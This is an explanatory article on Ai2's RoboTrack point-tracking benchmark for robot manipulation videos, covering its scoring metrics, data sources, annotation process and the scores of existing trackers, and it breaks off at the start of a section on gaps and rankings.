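# RoboTrack: Ai2's point-tracking benchmark, training data and models for robot manipulation

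## Point tracking and how it is scored

RoboTrack is a benchmark, a training dataset and a pair of AI models for point tracking, the task of following chosen spots on objects through a video. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it on 23 November 2026 with colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The benchmark, RoboTrack-Bench, has 307 real videos of robots and people handling objects, in which human annotators tracked 2,522 points. The training dataset, RoboTrack-15M, has 15 million tracks from a robot simulator. The two models, RoboTracker and RoboTracker-Warp, are existing trackers that the team trained a little further on the simulated tracks. Robotics systems often use trackers off the shelf, and those trackers score well on older robotics benchmarks. In its *RoboTrack* announcement,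 Ai2 asked whether such scores hold up across the varied scenes, camera angles and objects that robots encounter in practice. Shao, Argus and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboTrack Point Tracking for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* that they mostly do not, as nearly every tracker they ran did worse on the new videos than on RoboTAP, an older set of real tabletop videos.

### The task

A point tracker takes a video and a query point (x, y, t), where x and y give the point's position in the picture and t is the frame in which it has that position. For every frame, the tracker returns an estimated position and a yes-or-no label for whether the point is visible. *TAP-Vid* (Doersch, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed this formulation, and RoboTrack uses it unchanged.

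The query marks a physical spot on a surface. If that spot is a chip in the rim of a mug, the correct answer in each later frame is the chip's new position, even if the mug has turned, tipped or moved into shadow. The point is visible in the query frame by definition (Koppula, Rocco and colleagues, 2024, *TAPVid-3D*), but it can later go behind something or leave the picture, and the tracker has to label it as not visible in both cases. A single pixel must also be enough to identify the surface, so Doersch and colleagues leave out liquids, gases and transparent objects.

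Bounding boxes, object masks and optical flow are other ways of following things through video, but they have limits. Suppose a robot arm is lifting a knife, and its gripper hides the tip for half a second. A bounding box is a rectangle around the whole knife. It can still follow the knife while the tip is hidden, but it will look the same if the knife turns end for end. An object mask marks which pixels belong to the knife. When the gripper covers the tip, the mask gets shorter, and the pixel at its far end is now another part of the blade.

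Optical flow comes closest. It estimates how every pixel moves between two images, so adding up the movements from one frame to the next will carry a marker along with the tip. But when the gripper covers the tip, the pixel under the marker shows the gripper, so the next flow estimate describes the gripper's motion and the marker moves with it. Harley, Fang and Fragkiadaki (2022), in *Particle Video Revisited*, point out that modern flow estimates often chain together without much drift, but that the flow field no longer contains the target once something covers it. Doersch and colleagues tried chaining with RAFT, a strong flow model. On 1,189 YouTube clips, it got an Average Jaccard (the main score, from 0 to 100, explained below) of 34.5. Their own fairly simple point tracker, TAP-Net, got 46.6 and also beat chained flow on their other three datasets.

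A point tracker should label the tip of the knife as hidden for half a second and then find it again. Koppula and colleagues accordingly call the task an "occlusion-aware, temporal extension of optical flow". Trackers do not handle occlusion reliably. To argue for a new benchmark, Shao and colleagues use almost exactly this scene, in which leading trackers lose the tip of a knife after a gripper briefly covers it.

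The idea goes back to 2006, when Sand and Teller tried to combine feature tracking and optical flow in *Particle Video*. Feature tracking followed a few distinctive points over many frames, while optical flow covered every pixel but only from one frame to the next. The trajectories in *Particle Video* stopped when a point became hidden. Harley and colleagues revived the approach in 2022 with a neural network that processes eight frames together, so it can lose a point in some of them and still find it when it reappears. Later that year, Doersch and colleagues named the task "tracking any point" and published TAP-Vid, a benchmark whose scores have since become standard.

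### Why the training video is synthetic

Labelling tracks by hand is slow. Doersch and colleagues needed about 3.3 hours of annotator time to follow 30 points through a ten-second clip, or six to seven minutes per track, even with a tool that used optical flow to fill in the frames between clicks. At that rate, 15 million tracks of the same length would take more than 1.6 million hours. People can't label some points at all, because one spot on a blank wall or a plain plastic block looks like the next.

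Labeling points in a simulator takes little extra work because the program tracks where every object is at every moment. Doersch and colleagues pick a pixel in one frame, work out which spot on which object it shows, and store that spot in the object's own coordinates. For each other frame, they move the spot with the object and project it back into the image. To check whether the spot is visible, they compare its distance from the camera with that of the surface rendered there. If the spot is more than about 1% farther away, something is in front of it. Harley and colleagues needed a less direct method because they started from an existing synthetic dataset for optical flow. They chained its exact flow over eight frames, kept only the chains that passed a set of consistency checks, and pasted in moving objects from other videos to create occlusions.

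Most trackers since then have trained on Kubric. *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that generates datasets by joining a physics simulator (PyBullet) to a 3D renderer (Blender), but in the point-tracking literature the name usually means the clips it produces. Doersch and colleagues took theirs from the MOVi-E collection, where each clip has up to 23 scanned household objects in front of a real-world background. Most of the objects lie still while a few fall in and scatter on impact, and the camera moves. Each clip lasts 24 frames, or two seconds. The version used to train *TAPTR* (2024), a later tracker, has 11,000 clips with 2,048 annotated points in each. That makes about 22 million tracks, so RoboTrack-15M is not unusually large, though the content of its videos is new.

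Training on this material carries over to real footage, with losses. TAP-Net, trained on Kubric alone, scored 65.4 on Kubric clips that Doersch and colleagues had held back, 46.6 on the YouTube clips and 38.4 on DAVIS, a set of 30 real videos that researchers had chosen as hard cases for another tracking task. Some of that drop surely comes from length, since the YouTube clips run to 250 frames. But when the same team trained TAP-Net further on the YouTube tracks, its DAVIS score rose from 38.4 to 41.5, so real tracks evidently teach something that Kubric doesn't. The team still recommended training on synthetic video and keeping the real clips for testing. Their reasoning was that people will use trackers in settings nobody has annotated, and a tracker that has never seen the test domain gives a better idea of how that will go. (Some later teams have found a way round the labelling cost: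 they run an existing tracker on real video and train on its output, known as pseudo-labels.)

Kubric's videos don't show objects being picked up, which is a problem for robotics. They contain no hands or grippers, every object is rigid, and the two-second clips leave little room for a long occlusion. With RoboTrack-15M, Ai2 tries to supply the kind of video that Kubric lacks.

### The three scores

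TAP-Vid scoring first rescales all positions as if the picture were 256 by 256 pixels. It then produces three numbers, which papers usually multiply by 100.

Occlusion accuracy (OA) is the share of frames in which the tracker's visibility label is right. Where the point is doesn't enter into it.

Position accuracy covers only the frames in which the point is truly visible. It is the share of those frames in which the estimated position lies within a set distance of the true one, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. The tracker's visibility label does not affect the score, so a good position still counts when the tracker has wrongly labelled the point hidden.

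Average Jaccard (AJ) combines the two. At a given distance threshold, each frame can contribute to three counts:

- A true positive (TP) is a frame where the point is visible, the tracker labels it visible, and the estimate is within the threshold.
- A false positive (FP) is a frame where the tracker labels the point visible, but the point is really hidden or the estimate is too far off.
- A false negative (FN) is a frame where the point is visible, but the tracker labels it hidden or the estimate is too far off.

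The Jaccard value at that threshold is

TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and AJ is its average over the same five thresholds. A frame in which the point is hidden and the tracker labels it hidden appears in none of the counts.

If the point is visible and the tracker labels it visible but puts it too far from its true position, the frame counts as both a false positive and a false negative, so it enters the denominator twice. True positives and false negatives together make up all the truly visible frames, so Google DeepMind's scoring code, *evaluation_datasets.py*, gets the same result by dividing TP by that total plus FP. Positions during an occlusion, whether estimated or true, don't affect the score, so a tracker gets no credit for accurately guessing where a hidden point has gone.

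### Which frames count

A point can be visible in hundreds of frames, any of which could serve as the query. Shao and colleagues use "first query" evaluation, in which the query is the first frame where the point is visible and only later frames count toward the score. The alternative, "strided" evaluation, takes a new query every five frames wherever the point is visible and scores the tracker on all the other frames, including earlier ones.

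First-query mode is harder because the frames the tracker must fill in are, on average, farther from the labelled frame it is given. For a point that stays visible throughout a 250-frame clip, the average gap is about 125 frames, compared with about 83 in strided mode. TAP-Net's AJ on the YouTube clips is 46.6 with strided queries and 38.5 with first queries. The TAP-Net scores given earlier all use strided queries, and comparing them with first-query scores is not very informative.

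The scoring code pools all points and frames within a video before calculating that video's score. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over videos, so a clip with three tracks counts as much as a clip with thirty.

### A worked example

For example, a tracker might follow one point through the ten frames after its query. The point is visible in eight of them and hidden in two. The tracker labels it visible in seven of the eight, with position errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 pixels. In the remaining visible frame, it labels the point hidden and is 20 pixels off. It labels the point hidden in one of the two hidden frames and visible in the other.

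At the 1-pixel threshold there are two true positives. The other five frames with a "visible" label are too far off, and the mislabelled hidden frame makes six false positives. Those same five frames plus the eighth visible frame make six false negatives. That gives 2/14. Loosening the threshold moves frames out of both error counts at once:

| Threshold (pixels) | TP | FP | FN | Jaccard | Visible frames within threshold |
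|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2/14 = 0.14 | 2/8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/8 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/8 |
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/8 |

The five Jaccard values average 0.46, so AJ is about 46. The last column averages 0.60, so position accuracy is 60. The visibility label is correct in eight of ten frames, so OA is 80.

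A tracker could also score 80 in this example by labelling the point visible in every frame without looking at the video, because the point is visible 80% of the time. Points in RoboTrack-Bench are hidden for 22% of their frames on average, so the same strategy would get an OA of about 78 there. An OA in the mid-eighties is therefore only about seven points better than labelling every point visible.

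AJ gives no credit for an accurate position if the tracker wrongly labels the point hidden. In the example, if the estimate in the eighth visible frame had been half a pixel off instead of 20, still with the wrong "hidden" label, position accuracy would have risen from 60 to 72.5 and AJ would not have changed. If instead the tracker had wrongly labelled the point hidden in the frame where its estimate was 12 pixels off, OA would have dropped to 70. AJ would have risen from 46 to 47, because at four of the five thresholds the frame would have counted as one error instead of two. A tracker can therefore gain a little AJ by labelling a visible point hidden when its position estimate is uncertain.

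### Reading an AJ score

Because of the double counting, AJ is well below position accuracy even for a tracker that never gets visibility wrong. If a share p of the visible frames falls within the threshold, the remaining 1 − p count twice in the denominator, and the Jaccard value is p / (2 − p). This is 0.67 when p is 0.8 and 0.33 when p is 0.5. A tracker can therefore place most visible points quite well and still have an AJ in the sixties.

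Trackers also can't realistically score 100 on hand-labelled video, because human annotators don't fully agree on where a point is. Doersch and colleagues had different people annotate the same points in the DAVIS videos. Two annotators' tracks differed by 1.46 pixels on average at the 256-pixel scale. They were within 4 pixels of each other 92.5% of the time but within 1 pixel only 51.8% of the time, so a tracker's score at the tightest threshold depends partly on who labelled the video. Applying the formula above to the annotators' agreement at all five thresholds gives an AJ of roughly 77 for one person scored against the other, even assuming they never disagreed about visibility. In a separate check, the team had annotators label simulated videos with known true positions, and those labels scored 81.4. Both figures come from different videos and annotators than RoboTrack's, whose tracks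 went through an extra checking pass, so they are only a rough guide to the ceiling on RoboTrack-Bench.

The rescaling also makes the thresholds look stricter than they are. Many RoboTrack-Bench videos are 1,280 by 720 pixels, so one scoring pixel covers 5 original pixels horizontally and about 2.8 vertically. In these videos, the loosest threshold accepts an estimate up to 80 original pixels off horizontally, a sixteenth of the picture's width. In a close-up of a knife, an error that large could span most of the blade.

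## RoboTrack-Bench, the test on real videos

The 307 clips in RoboTrack-Bench come from four existing datasets. Shao and colleagues picked clips that varied in scene, action and camera angle.

### The four sources

More than half of the clips come from DROID, a large 2024 collection of robot recordings made outside controlled lab setups. The DROID clips all show a single Franka, an arm that many research labs use. Another 48 clips come from MolmoAct2, a 2026 Ai2 project on models that control robots. Half of these show a pair of YAM arms working together, and half show the SO-100, a small, low-cost arm.

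EgoVerse, also from 2026, is a dataset for training robots, made up mainly of first-person video of people. Of its 50 clips in the benchmark, 25 show human hands and 25 show a robot called EVA. The Ego-Exo4D clips show only people. A consortium of 15 research institutions spent two years building that dataset, which has synchronised first-person and third-person video of skilled activities.

| Source | Robot or person | Resolution (pixels) | Exocentric clips | Egocentric clips | All clips | Tracks | Tracks per clip |
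|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, single camera | Franka | 1,280 × 720 | 103 | 40 | 143 | 1,236 | 8.6 |
| DROID, pairs | Franka | 1,280 × 720 and 672 × 376 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 64 | 2.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | Two YAM arms | 640 × 360 | 23 | 1 | 24 | 263 | 11.0 |
| MolmoAct2 | SO-100 | 640 × 480 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 257 | 10.7 |
| EgoVerse | EVA | 640 × 480 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 265 | 10.6 |
| EgoVerse | Human | 640 × 360 to 640 × 480 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 241 | 9.6 |
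| Ego-Exo4D, pairs | Human | 1,920 × 1,080 and 1,408 × 1,408 | 21 | 21 | 42 | 196 | 4.7 |
| Total | | | 198 | 109 | 307 | 2,522 | 8.2 |

An exocentric camera films the scene from outside, while an egocentric camera moves with the person or robot performing the task. A robot's egocentric camera is usually on its wrist, near the gripper, so even a stationary point on the table moves through the frame when the arm moves.

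The clips average 223 frames and range from 26 to 785. They include an SO-100 lifting cutlery, two hands working with a cloth, a marker going into a cup and a bicycle wheel turning.

Because every clip counts equally, the Franka clips account for 54% of the benchmark score. Camera views are also spread unevenly across the robots, and 52 of the 63 egocentric robot clips show a Franka. EgoVerse's EVA robot clips are all exocentric and its human clips are all egocentric, so if a tracker does worse on the human clips, the cause could be either the hands or the camera view.

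### Pairs filmed from two cameras

Sixty-six of the clips form 33 pairs, 12 from DROID and 21 from Ego-Exo4D. In each pair, an exocentric and an egocentric camera recorded the same interaction at the same time. According to Ai2, the annotators marked the same physical points in both synchronised videos. A spot on a cup therefore has a known position in both videos whenever both cameras can see it.

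Researchers could use the pairs to test whether a program can take a point in the room camera's picture and find it in the wrist camera's picture. This ability would help when someone picks a target in a wide shot and the arm then has to work from a close-up. The pairs could also show how often a point stays visible to one camera when the gripper hides it from the other. Shao and colleagues report no such experiments, and they score the two videos in each pair separately.

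The paired clips have fewer tracks than the rest. Those from DROID average 2.7 tracks, compared with 8.6 for DROID's other clips, probably because the annotators needed points that both cameras could see. If every point has a track in both videos of its pair, the 260 tracks in the pairs cover only 130 physical points.

This affects the scoring a little. The paired clips contain about 10% of the tracks but count for more than a fifth of the benchmark score. On average, losing track of one point in a DROID pair lowers a tracker's score about three times as much as losing one in another DROID clip. The 307 clips cover at most 274 separate interactions, because each pair shows one interaction twice.

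### How the annotators made the tracks

Shao and colleagues based their procedure on TAP-Vid's. An annotator first watched the whole clip and chose five points on any kind of object. Exocentric robot videos mostly show tables, walls and other things that don't move, so annotators could choose only points that move during the clip. The instructions also encouraged them to look for interesting motion and occlusions. The annotator placed each point in the first frame where it appeared, which became its query frame. For 79% of the tracks, this was the first frame of the clip.

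Each point then got one of three labels, depending on what it lay on: the robot or person, an object they were manipulating, or a static object. Points on static objects can still meet the rule about moving points because the edge of a table, for example, shifts in the picture when the camera moves. Ai2 intends the labels for future analysis, and Shao and colleagues don't give separate scores for the three groups. Such scores would show, for example, whether trackers lose the object more often than the arm holding it.

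Next, the annotator clicked on a point, and a program used SEA-RAFT, an optical flow model, to estimate its position in every later frame. The estimates were usually accurate for only a few frames, so the annotator checked the track and clicked on the point again wherever the track had drifted off it.

Suppose the annotator clicks on a rivet in a knife's handle in frame 1, and by frame 40 the marker has drifted a few pixels onto the blade. A second click puts it back on the rivet in frame 40, but the frames in between still contain the drift. To correct them, the program uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, to find the path between the two clicks that best matches the optical flow. In TAP-Vid's version of the tool, which this one closely follows, the network's nodes are pixels in successive frames, and a step from one frame to the next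 counts as longer the more it departs from the movement the flow model estimated. The path has to end at the rivet, so the program spreads the correction over the frames where it conflicts least with the flow.

The clicks divide each track into segments. For any segment, the annotator could replace the flow-based path with a straight line between the two clicks, which Shao and colleagues found helpful for certain points. The annotator could also mark the segment as occluded, and then didn't have to locate the point. Tracks with fewer corrections were often smoother, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that the flow tool helped a lot. It probably did, but a smooth track can still be slightly off if nobody noticed a small error in the flow model's output.

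Finally, a second group of annotators checked every track frame by frame for errors in position and visibility. They made minor corrections and accepted only tracks that were fully correct. This should make the labels more reliable than a single pass would. It could also have made the benchmark somewhat easier, if the rejected tracks were mostly ones with long or confusing occlusions. Shao and colleagues don't say how many tracks the checkers rejected.

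They also don't explain how five points per clip became an average of 8.2 tracks. The simplest guess is that some clips went through the process more than once. But two rounds of five would give at most ten tracks, and the YAM, SO-100 and EVA clips all average more than ten, so some of those clips must have had a third round or more than five points in a round.

The annotators may have come from Prolific, a company that recruits people online for research and data labelling. In *How Ai2 built a new benchmark for robotics videos*, Prolific's Denison (2026) says Ai2 used the company's annotators to create "the first real-world benchmark for robotics videos". This benchmark is likely to be RoboTrack-Bench.

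### Comparison with RGB-Stacking and RoboTAP

Before RoboTrack-Bench, researchers mostly tested point tracking for robots on two datasets, RGB-Stacking and RoboTAP. RGB-Stacking has simulated videos of a robot stacking blocks, made in 2021 for research on stacking. The TAP-Vid team later added tracks from the simulator. RoboTAP has real videos of a robot working at a table, with tracks made by human annotators. Vecerik and colleagues created it alongside a method for controlling robots with point tracks. Shao and colleagues describe both datasets as fairly controlled, with little clutter and limited variety in objects and camera positions.

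| | RGB-Stacking | RoboTAP | RoboTrack-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Videos | 50 | 265 | 307 |
| Frames per video | 250 | 272 | 223 |
| Points per video | 30 | 43.7 | 8.2 |
| Resolution (pixels) | 256 × 256 | 296 × 222 | 640 × 360 or more |
| Camera views | Exocentric | Both | Both |
| Embodiments | One robot | One robot | Four robots, human hands |
| Static points (under 1 pixel of movement) | 37% | 20% | 2.2% |
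| Static points (under 1% of the image diagonal) | 47% | 35% | 6% |
| Points occluded at least once | 48% | 56% | 57% |

RoboTrack-Bench has the most videos, but RoboTAP has more than four times as many tracks, about 11,600 (videos multiplied by points per video). Without the static points in either dataset, RoboTAP still has over three times as many. RoboTrack-Bench adds variety in robots, places and cameras, and its videos have much higher resolution. Its smallest frames have about 3.5 times as many pixels as RoboTAP's, and a 1,280 by 720 frame has 14 times as many.

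The two rows for static points differ because they use different thresholds. In the main comparison, Shao and colleagues count a point as static if it moves less than one pixel when the picture is 256 pixels high. In an appendix, they use 1% of the image diagonal instead. At the same height, that is about 5.2 pixels for a widescreen picture, 4.3 for RoboTAP's frames and 3.6 for RGB-Stacking's square frames. The looser threshold adds 15 percentage points to RoboTAP's share, which suggests that many of its points move only slightly.

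RoboTrack-Bench has the fewest static points under either threshold, largely because the annotators were told to pick moving ones. The videos contain plenty of still background. The choice makes sense for a test of manipulation, because a robot needs to follow the things that move, and a tracker can score well on a still point with little actual tracking. A score on RoboTrack-Bench therefore measures performance on selected moving points, and a tracker would probably do better on points scattered at random over the same videos.

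The points that move tend to move a long way. For the median track, the greatest distance between any two positions is 14% of the image diagonal, or about 200 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 video. Shao and colleagues consider this figure consistent with their aim of finding intricate arm movements more than large sweeps of the camera.

Occlusion, however, is about as common in RoboTrack-Bench as in RoboTAP. The share of points that are hidden at least once is 57% in RoboTrack-Bench and 56% in RoboTAP, and RoboTAP has many more such points in absolute terms, although Shao and colleagues list occlusions among the things that RoboTrack-Bench covers most. In RoboTrack-Bench, 39% of points disappear and come back at least once, and about 18% disappear once and stay hidden until the clip ends. The points that stay hidden test whether a tracker can tell that a point is out of sight, but not whether it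 can find the point again.

### Two newer benchmarks

Other researchers have also argued that the older benchmarks are too easy. In *Is This Tracker On?*, Demler, Chauhan and Gkioxari (2025) introduced ITTO, a benchmark of real videos with human annotations. They wanted to include the complex motion, occlusion and range of objects that they found largely missing from existing tests. The videos come from the public datasets MOSE, LVOS and Ego4D, the last of which contains first-person recordings of people. RoboTrack-Bench shares much of ITTO's aim but concentrates on robots and hands manipulating objects, while ITTO tests point tracking in general.

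TAPVid-MV, which Koppula and colleagues published in September 2026, tests 3D tracking across several cameras. Its videos are closer to RoboTrack-Bench's because it also uses DROID, the source of most RoboTrack-Bench clips. But Shao and colleagues point out that its DROID tracks cover only the robot and the static background.

This limitation comes from a way of getting tracks on real robot video without labeling points by hand. A robot's joint sensors record the angle of each joint, so a program can calculate where every part of the arm is in space. If the camera's position is also available, the program can project any spot on the arm into the picture. It can't locate a mug or a knife this way, because they have no joint sensors. It can also mark a hidden spot on the arm as visible, because it may not account for another object in front of the arm.

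Such a test can measure whether a tracker follows the arm from several angles, but it leaves out the object in the gripper, which is often what the robot most needs to follow. RoboTrack-Bench has human-made tracks on gripped objects, but only in two dimensions, and only 12 of its pairs come from DROID.

### Limits of the benchmark

Shao and colleagues call their benchmark "modest in scale" and attribute this to the effort that careful checking takes. At the TAP-Vid annotators' pace, annotating 2,522 tracks would take between 250 and 300 hours, not counting the checking.

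The small size matters most for comparisons between sources. Outside DROID, each group has only 24 to 42 clips, and Shao and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences within these groups. If a tracker scores a point higher on the 24 SO-100 clips, two or three unusual videos could account for the difference.

The tasks are also less varied than the robots. Shao and colleagues say that deformable objects and tool use are underrepresented. The benchmark includes some examples, such as the cloth and a blanket that someone pulls to the edge of a table, but too few for a team building a laundry-folding robot to learn much from the overall score.

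The labels around occlusions are less certain than the rest. Annotators had to decide in which frame the gripper covered the point and in which frame the point reappeared. They also had to find the same spot again, even if the object had turned while the spot was hidden. A timing mistake affects a few visibility labels, but marking the wrong spot can shift the labelled position in every later frame. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that tracks through occlusions are "inherently ambiguous even for annotators".

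Unlike the TAP-Vid team, Shao and colleagues report no test of how often two annotators disagree. Without one, it's hard to say how much of a tracker's error on reappearing points comes from the tracker itself.

### Getting the videos

The benchmark has 307 videos, but the download doesn't include all of them. The dataset's page on the hosting site Hugging Face shows only 265 rows, according to Park (2026) in *Ai2, 실제 로봇 조작 영상용 포인트 추적 벤치마크와 시뮬레이션 학습 데이터 RoboTrack 공개*, a post on a Korean forum for users of the software library PyTorch. (RoboTAP also has 265 videos, but this is a coincidence.) For the 42 Ego-Exo4D clips, Ai2 provides the identifier of the original video and where each clip starts and ends, but not the footage. Users have to get permission from the Ego-Exo4D project, then run a script that downloads the originals and cuts out the clips.

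The reason is licensing. DROID's licence (CC-BY 4.0) lets people redistribute the videos if they give credit. EgoVerse's (CC-BY-SA 4.0) also requires adapted versions to carry the same licence. Ego-Exo4D has its own licence agreement. *EgoExoBench Video Data*, the video collection for another benchmark, leaves out its Ego-Exo4D material because of the same restriction and sends users to the official source.

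The missing clips change what the benchmark tests. They include all 21 exocentric videos of people and 21 of the 33 synchronised pairs. In the remaining 265 clips, people appear only in EgoVerse's egocentric footage, and the Franka's share rises from 54% to 63%.

Leaving out Ego-Exo4D also raises scores, because it is one of the harder sources. When recalculated from the scores that Shao and colleagues give for each source, the AJ of all ten models they tested rises by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is as large as some of the improvements researchers report between one tracker and the next, so a score on 265 clips isn't directly comparable to a published score on 307.

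Even with all 307 clips, results may not exactly match the published scores. According to Ai2's instructions, which Park cites, scores on the 265 downloadable clips reproduce to within 0.01 AJ. With the Ego-Exo4D clips added, two trackers scored about 0.1 AJ above their published results on the full benchmark, because the script re-encodes the video. If those 42 clips caused the whole difference, re-encoding raised their average by roughly 0.7 points. Anyone comparing two trackers on Ego-Exo4D should therefore run both on the same files.

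## How existing trackers scored on RoboTrack-Bench

Of the existing trackers that Shao and colleagues tested, CoWTracker did best on RoboTrack-Bench, with an AJ of 63.9. It scored 70.5 on RoboTAP and 85.5 on RGB-Stacking. The team ran eight publicly released models on these three robotics benchmarks and on two general ones from TAP-Vid, DAVIS and Kinetics (the set of YouTube clips).

The test covers eight models with four designs. Three of the models are versions of CoTracker3, and two are versions of AllTracker, which tracks every pixel in the picture at once. TAPNext and BootsTAPNext share an architecture. The last model, CoWTracker, is by far the largest, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

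### CoTracker3 and pseudo-labelling

*CoTracker3* (Karaev, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker that follows many points jointly. Its first estimate places every point at its query position in all frames. It then compares the image around the query with the image around the current estimate in each other frame, and a neural network uses the comparison to correct the position, the visibility label and a confidence value over several rounds. In each round the network also passes information between points, so when a gripper covers the tip of a knife, visible points on the handle help to place the tip.

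In the team's tests, sharing information between points raised position accuracy from 35.9 to 41.0 for hidden points and from 71.3 to 72.9 for visible ones. The tests used Dynamic Replica, a set of simulated videos in which the true positions of hidden points are known.

CoTracker3 comes in two versions. The online version processes the video in short overlapping windows and only tracks forward, so it can track live video indefinitely. The offline version processes the whole video at once. This lets it use later frames to work out where a point was while it was hidden, but long videos can exhaust the computer's memory.

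To train on real video, Karaev and colleagues used pseudo-labels from existing trackers. They collected about 100,000 internet-style videos, mostly of people and animals, and trained the released models on 15,000 of them. They used four teacher models, all trained only on synthetic video: both versions of CoTracker3, its predecessor CoTracker, and the older model TAPIR. For each batch of videos, the training program ran a randomly chosen teacher and trained the new model to reproduce the positions that teacher predicted.

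Karaev and colleagues suggest that a model can end up better than the teachers it copies because the teachers' mistakes partly cancel out and the model adapts to the look of real footage. The second effect seems to matter a lot, because a model trained only on its own predictions still improved from 62.2 to 63.5 AJ, averaged over the TAP-Vid benchmarks. With all four teachers, it reached 64.0. The gains levelled off after about 30,000 videos.

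The program chose query points with SIFT, an older algorithm that finds distinctive spots in an image, and skipped any video where it found too few. The training therefore includes few points on blank tabletops and plain plastic parts, a bias that could matter for robotics.

### TAPNext and BootsTAPNext

*TAPNext* (Zholus, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without the components that other teams designed specially for tracking. It treats tracking as next-token prediction, the way language models produce text. TAPNext cuts each frame into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers the network can process. Each tracked point also gets one token per frame. The token for the query frame contains the query position, and the rest are blanks for the network to fill in.

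Within a frame, the point's token exchanges information with the patches and the other points. A recurrent layer then carries a running summary to the next frame. TAPNext is fast because this summary has a fixed size and the network doesn't use future frames. When tracking 256 points on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, it returns each frame's positions in about 5 milliseconds, compared with up to 80 milliseconds for CoTracker3's online version.

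BootsTAPNext is TAPNext after further training on pseudo-labels for real footage, which comes from a collection of about 15 million internet clips. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model itself, produces these labels by tracking points in the clean video. The student learns to track the same points in a distorted and compressed version. This stage lasted only 1,500 steps. If it used the first stage's batch size of 256 videos, the model saw at most 384,000 of the clips.

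Both models were trained on 48-frame clips and have trouble with long videos. Zholus and colleagues report "significant failure" beyond 150 frames. In *TAPNext++*, Jung, Zholus and colleagues (2026) gave BootsTAPNext the same still image repeatedly, and its estimates began to drift off the points after about 150 frames even though nothing moved. DAVIS clips have about 100 frames at most, but the videos in all three robotics benchmarks average well over 200.

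### How the team ran the trackers

Shao and colleagues had good reason to run every model themselves, because published scores are often calculated under different rules. For example, AllTracker's developers cut videos off at 600 frames and tracked only the points visible at the start, whereas Shao and colleagues scored every annotated point over the full length of every RoboTAP and Kinetics video.

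*CoWTracker* (Lai, Insafutdinov and colleagues, 2026) reports RoboTAP scores of 73.2 for CoWTracker and 71.9 for AllTracker, but the re-test gave 70.5 and 68.5. Both trackers score 9.3 points lower on RoboTrack-Bench than their published RoboTAP figures, but when both benchmarks are scored under the same rules, the drop is 6.6 points for CoWTracker and 5.9 for AllTracker. The table in *CoWTracker* also gives CoTracker3's online version 55.8 on both RoboTAP and Kinetics. Karaev and colleagues report 66.4 on RoboTAP, so someone probably copied the Kinetics figures into the wrong column.

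In the re-test, TAPNext and BootsTAPNext scored 4.5 and 4.9 points lower on Kinetics than Zholus and colleagues had published, but slightly higher on DAVIS.

Each tracker also received frames at its own input resolution: 256 by 256 pixels for CoTracker3, TAPNext and BootsTAPNext, 384 by 512 for AllTracker and 336 by 560 for CoWTracker. AllTracker and CoWTracker therefore received about three times as many pixels per frame as the others. Higher resolution can raise a score by a point or two. Zholus and colleagues list another tracker, LocoTrack, at 63.0 on DAVIS with 256 by 256 frames and 64.8 with 384 by 512 frames, though its Kinetics score fell slightly at the higher resolution. Some of AllTracker and CoWTracker's lead may therefore come from higher input resolution rather than better tracking.

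### The scores

"Mix" in the table stands for AllTracker's own combination of tracking and optical flow datasets. The last column shows the difference between each model's RoboTrack-Bench and RoboTAP scores.

| Tracker | Training data | RoboTrack-Bench | RoboTAP | RGB-Stacking | DAVIS | Kinetics | Change from RoboTAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTracker3 (offline) | Kubric | 59.8 | 59.2 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 53.4 | +0.6 |
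| CoTracker3 (offline) | Kubric + 15,000 real videos | 60.2 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 54.8 | −4.5 |
| CoTracker3 (online) | Kubric + 15,000 real videos | 61.8 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 64.4 | 55.1 | −4.0 |
| TAPNext | Kubric | 55.1 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 62.8 | 48.8 | −3.6 |
| BootsTAPNext | Kubric + 15 million real clips | 60.2 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 52.4 | −3.0 |
| AllTracker | Kubric | 61.4 | 67.5 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 55.8 | −6.1 |
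| AllTracker | Kubric + mix | 62.6 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 56.3 | −5.9 |
| CoWTracker | Kubric | 63.9 | 70.5 | 85.5 | 66.1 | 57.6 | −6.6 |

Seven of the eight models have an AJ 3.0 to 6.6 points lower on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP. The offline CoTracker3 trained only on Kubric instead rises from 59.2 to 59.8. It still places points slightly less accurately on RoboTrack-Bench (73.2 against 73.7) and makes more visibility errors (an OA of 84.6 against 85.9). Its AJ can rise anyway because AJ depends on how the two kinds of error combine in each video.

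The exception seems to come from a weak result on RoboTAP. Training the same model on the 15,000 real videos raises its RoboTAP score by 5.5 points but its RoboTrack-Bench score by only 0.4.

According to Ai2's announcement, the leading trackers score "much lower" on RoboTrack-Bench than on existing robotics benchmarks. That fits RGB-Stacking, where the differences run from 5 to 22 points, better than it fits RoboTAP. RoboTrack-Bench isn't the hardest of the five benchmarks, since every model scores 5.4 to 7.8 points lower on Kinetics. ITTO is harder still, at least for CoTracker3, which scored 42.0 there in tests by Demler and colleagues.

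### Gaps and rankings

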